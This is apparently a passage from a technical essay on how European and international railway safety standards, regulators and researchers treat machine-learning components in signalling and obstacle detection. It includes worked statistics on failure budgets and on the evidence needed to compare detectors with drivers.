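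A developer who uses a technique rated NR must record why in the project's quality assurance plan or a related document. An assessor from outside the project team then judges the choice. CENELEC lists some combinations of techniques that the assessor must accept if the developer has applied them correctly, and none includes AI. If the developer justifies a different set, the assessor "may find this acceptable". A supplier could therefore spend years on a learned component before finding out whether the assessor will accept it.

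Other entries in the standard are harder for a learned model to satisfy than the entry on AI itself. In the table, Basic Integrity is the grade for software whose effect on safety is below SIL 1.

| Technique | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Traceability from requirements to software | Recommended | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
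| Measuring how much of the code the tests cover | No recommendation | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Safety bag | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended |

Developers cannot trace a learned model's parts to individual requirements. The standard lets them justify leaving out a highly recommended technique but not a mandatory one, and traceability is mandatory at SIL 3 and 4. At those levels, the traceability entry is therefore closer to a ban on learned models than the AI entry is, and deleting the AI entry would not by itself allow neural networks in an interlocking. A developer could argue that tracing requirements to training and test data is enough, but the assessor would have to agree.

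The standard is less strict at SIL 1 and 2, where the developer can propose an alternative to traceability. Below SIL 1, it is neutral on AI. An obstacle warning that helps a driver could fall below SIL 1 if the safety case does not rely on it and its false alarms cannot cause serious harm.

### The draft amendment of 2026

CENELEC is amending the standard because people have misunderstood its provisions on AI, but it is keeping the ratings unchanged. BSI's *NWIP EN 50716:2023/prA1 Railway Applications*, the British standards body's notice of the proposal, explains that they are unchanged because the railway has no mature, widely accepted standards for verifying AI that a less restrictive rule could refer to.

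The draft amendment, CENELEC's *Railway Applications*, went out for comment in April 2026 with a deadline of 26 June, and publication is planned for April 2027. It adds guidance but no technical requirements. Its main clarification is that the table containing the AI entry covers functions that run in service. The table does not directly apply to support tools or to producing source code and application data, such as a station's control table.

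A developer could therefore let a language model draft a control table without coming under the NR rating. The standard's rules for tools would still apply, and they class any tool whose output can end up in the safety software with compilers. Some cloud-based tools change over time, so the draft advises developers to record the version they used and consider keeping a local copy.

This is reasonable for a tool that suggests tests, because a poor suggestion can only fail to reveal a fault. It is riskier for a tool that drafts the limits, because an unnoticed mistake enters the interlocking even though no AI runs there.

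The draft repeats four problems from the 2023 text. CENELEC is not yet confident that existing techniques, or those under development, can solve them:

- The training data has to be accurate, and complete enough that a situation missing from it is unlikely to occur in service.
- Nobody can analyse the structure of the trained software, so testers do not know how much of its behaviour their tests cover.
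- A model is useful because it handles cases that nobody specified, but this makes it hard to confirm that it has learned the right function.
- A small change to an image can completely change the model's answer, because the model learns correlations and not causes.

### International guidance on AI and functional safety

Engineers often need to know how closely an AI is connected to a safety function, but EN 50716 offers little help. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), technical report TR 5469, distinguishes AI inside a safety function from conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and also covers AI that helps to design safety functions. The table below lists the levels in its example classification, with railway examples added in the right-hand column.

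| Level | Position of the AI | Railway example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can lead to automatic decisions | An obstacle detector that decides whether a driverless train brakes |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model that diagnoses faults inside an interlocking |
| B1 and B2 | Used only during development | A language model that drafts a control table |
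| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A traffic management model that requests routes |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated from it | A model that drafts timetables months in advance |

Route requests belong at level C because they affect how often the interlocking has to prevent something dangerous. The ISO/IEC technical report gives a change in the demand on a safety system as an example of this level. It also notes that some international safety standards explicitly forbid AI, which may help explain why people read EN 50716 as a ban.

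Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, points out that TR 5469 contains no binding requirements, although courts may still treat it as evidence of good practice. Ladkin also criticises TR 5469 for describing AI as a conventional algorithm that consults a learned model and produces an output such as a prediction. This description does not fit adaptive control, where the learned part changes the commands to the machine. In the early 2000s, NASA tested such a system on a modified F-15, partly so that a pilot could keep flying normally after losing some control surfaces. A learned system that drives a train by setting its traction and brakes is closer to NASA's system than to a model that answers queries.

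A successor series, TS 22440, will go further. Part 1 sets requirements for the same three uses of AI and works alongside existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. BSI says a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is developing the series. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. If the finished series offers accepted ways to verify a learned model, CENELEC will lose its main reason for leaving the ratings unchanged.

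### Laws and regulators

Under the EU's AI Act, in its original 2024 form, binding duties for a learned signalling component would come mainly through rail law. The Act exempts products under the rail interoperability directive from most of its direct duties for high-risk AI, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rail rules on AI safety components. These requirements include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

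Britain has chosen to apply its existing safety law to AI rather than write AI-specific rules. The Office of Rail and Road planned to publish a Digital Safety Strategy by the end of September 2026. Updated guidance on how existing legal duties and the common safety method apply to AI was due by the end of December. A review of the main British rail safety regulations had found that few people in the industry knew about the available standards and guidance, so clearer guidance might help developers as much as new rules would. The regulator also plans to report by March 2027 on whether sandboxes, which are supervised trials under adapted regulation, could help with AI.

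The French safety authority authorises a whole vehicle or fixed installation, never an algorithm on its own. A change must not reduce the safety of the railway as a whole. A weak learned component could therefore pass if the rest of the system limits the effect of its errors, and an accurate one could fail if the train around it responds badly.

### The case for keeping the restriction

The French authority's conditions for authorising learned components show why CENELEC's four problems matter in practice. Boucault and colleagues require a developer to demonstrate a stated accuracy for a stated area of use. For example, a model that has to recognise signals showing "proceed" may be of a type that cannot separate them perfectly from all others. Its training images may omit some situations, and its training may stop at a solution that is good but not the best available. The authority does not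 expect current methods to provide a formal proof of accuracy, so it assumes that part of the safety case will be statistical.

A developer also has to monitor the model in service, because its accuracy can fall even if nobody changes the model. A sensor may age, a new windscreen may have a different tint, or the railway may install signal lamps in a new housing. Boucault and colleagues leave open whether the certificate should have to be renewed periodically.

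After an accident, investigators must be able to rerun the model in the same state and on the same inputs. This may mean stopping all learning before the model enters service. It also means deciding whether to store raw or processed sensor data, since processed data would not reveal a fault in the processing.

Finally, staff need the skills and tools to examine the model's output critically. Specialists can do this after an incident, but during operation the person on duty has only the time and tools available at that moment. A train at 80 km/h travels 222 m in ten seconds, which is nearly the 247 m the Dutch test train would need to stop. Human scrutiny can therefore work well for maintenance advice, but it cannot protect a person on the track from a detector's mistake.

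Supporters of learned components have a good reply on reproducibility, because investigators can rerun a frozen model on recorded images but cannot rerun a driver's perception. Nobody can trace a driver's judgement to written requirements either. The comparison with drivers is less convincing on accuracy, because railways have long experience of how drivers fail and have built protection around those failures.

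The restriction is easy to defend for signals, points and routes. Conventional logic already controls them and engineers can prove its properties, so a learned interlocking would add uncertainty for no clear gain. It is harder to decide whether to allow learned perception, because no adequate conventional alternative exists.

### Giving the model part of the failure budget

Safety standards set a permitted rate for random hardware failures but rely on a strict development process to prevent software errors. Braband and Schäbe propose treating a learned model as a statistical model and allocating part of the permitted random failure rate to its wrong answers.

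They also read the general safety standard, IEC 61508, more narrowly. The standard discourages AI at SIL 2 through SIL 4, but in their view this refers to AI that corrects faults or rearranges a system after a failure, which would make the system unpredictable. A model that is a planned part of the system could still be statistically predictable.

Their worked example sorts objects into two classes by a single measured value. Here is a railway version. Suppose a sensor's readings average 0 on an occupied track and 5 on a clear one. In both cases they follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The model reports "clear" when the reading is above a threshold z. Its chance of calling an occupied track clear is:

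α = 1 − Φ(z)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For a SIL 1 function that acts only when needed, IEC 61508 allows a failure probability of up to 0.1 each time. Braband and Schäbe give half of this to the hardware and half to the algorithm. The algorithm's share also has to cover errors in estimating the average and the spread from samples. If γ is the chance that each estimate's safety margin is too small, then:

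α + 2γ = 0.05, for example with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

Even if the average and spread were known exactly, an α of 0.025 would put the threshold at 1.96, and the model would misclassify about 0.1% of clear tracks as occupied. For SIL 4 the limit is 0.0001, and the same split reduces α to 0.000025. The threshold would then rise to 4.06, and the model would misclassify about 17% of clear tracks as occupied, which staff would have to work around.

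The proposal depends even more on the assumed distribution. At a threshold of 4.06, an occupied track should read as clear once in 40,000 readings, but this holds only if the assumed bell curve is accurate far from the average. By the 3/n rule, checking that rate directly would take about 120,000 representative readings from occupied tracks, none of them above the threshold. Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that a real application would have to justify the distribution, and camera images have no simple one. The Siemens student contest, which grew out of their paper, showed how hard such an argument is even in two dimensions.

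Ladkin describes statistical evaluation of safety software as controversial. One reason for caution is that a model repeats its mistakes, as with the wagon hidden by low winter sun. It can therefore stay within its budget across the network and still be dangerous at one station. Supporters could propose a separate budget for each location or lighting condition, but each budget would need its own evidence.

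A stronger reply is to limit which kinds of model are allowed. Braband and Schäbe suggest this because simpler models are easier to analyse. ISO/IEC similarly considers that a model can comply with safety requirements where a known scientific relationship links its inputs to its output. A model that predicts braking distance from speed, slope and brake pressure could meet this condition, but no physical law describes what every person on a track looks like, so a model that detects people in camera images could not.

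Braband and Schäbe's other solution is to have a conventional system check the AI's dangerous decisions. This works for route requests and train speed, but not yet for a claim that the track is empty. Their statistical proposal is therefore most needed for such claims, which is also where it is hardest to apply.

### Does strictness delay safer trains?

Critics of the restriction can argue that delay also leads to deaths. According to the research that Thomas and Conrad cite, drivers can avoid only about 30% of collisions with obstacles. Suppose a network has 100 situations a year that would end in such a collision without intervention, and a learned detector could prevent 50 of them. Drivers would prevent about 30, so each year of delay in replacing them with the detector would result in about 20 more collisions.

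However, a railway can use the detector and keep the driver. If the two failed independently, at least one would prevent the collision in 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 65% of cases, compared with 50% for the detector alone. The real gain would be smaller, because some obstacles appear too late for anyone to stop. Such a detector only adds braking, and if the safety case claims no credit for it, the standard may allow it at Basic Integrity, where AI has no negative rating. In that case, the restriction delays removing the driver more than it delays the safety improvement.

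The argument is stronger where a line cannot find or afford enough drivers. If a driverless service would attract people who now travel by car, it might save lives even with an imperfect detector. Supporters would need to show how many people would switch and how the risks of the train and car journeys compare.

### What evidence would settle the dispute?

Much of the disagreement is about whether to compare a detector with a driver or with a design target. If drivers prevent only 30% of obstacle collisions, a detector no better than a driver would prevent three representative ones in a row only about 3% of the time (0.3³). Three successes out of three would show, with 95% statistical confidence, that a detector is better than a driver. Showing that it meets the EU's strictest design target would take about 300,000 encounters without a miss, assuming one obstacle every 10,000 hours. Three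 successes in daylight would prove little about people lying on the track at dusk, so the railway would first have to agree on what counts as representative. The fairest test would give drivers and detectors the same situations and count the collisions each prevents.

The failure-budget proposal needs a different test. Developers would state an upper limit for their model's error rate in advance, and an independent body would test the model on a line and in a season missing from the training data. If developers state their limits with 95% confidence, about three in 60 models should exceed them by chance. If ten did, the method would almost certainly be underestimating the risk, because chance alone would produce that many only about once in 1,000 trials of 60 models. Testers would also have to repeat the measurements after a year in service and after changes to the cameras, to check whether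 the limits still held.

Good results would justify a change at the lower safety integrity levels first. EN 50716 already uses one set of ratings for SIL 1 and 2 and another for SIL 3 and 4. CENELEC could permit learned perception at SIL 1 and 2, under conditions like the French authority's, and keep the present rating at SIL 3 and 4. Even that change would be premature now, because no published driverless trial has measured a miss rate that an independent body could compare with a driver's.
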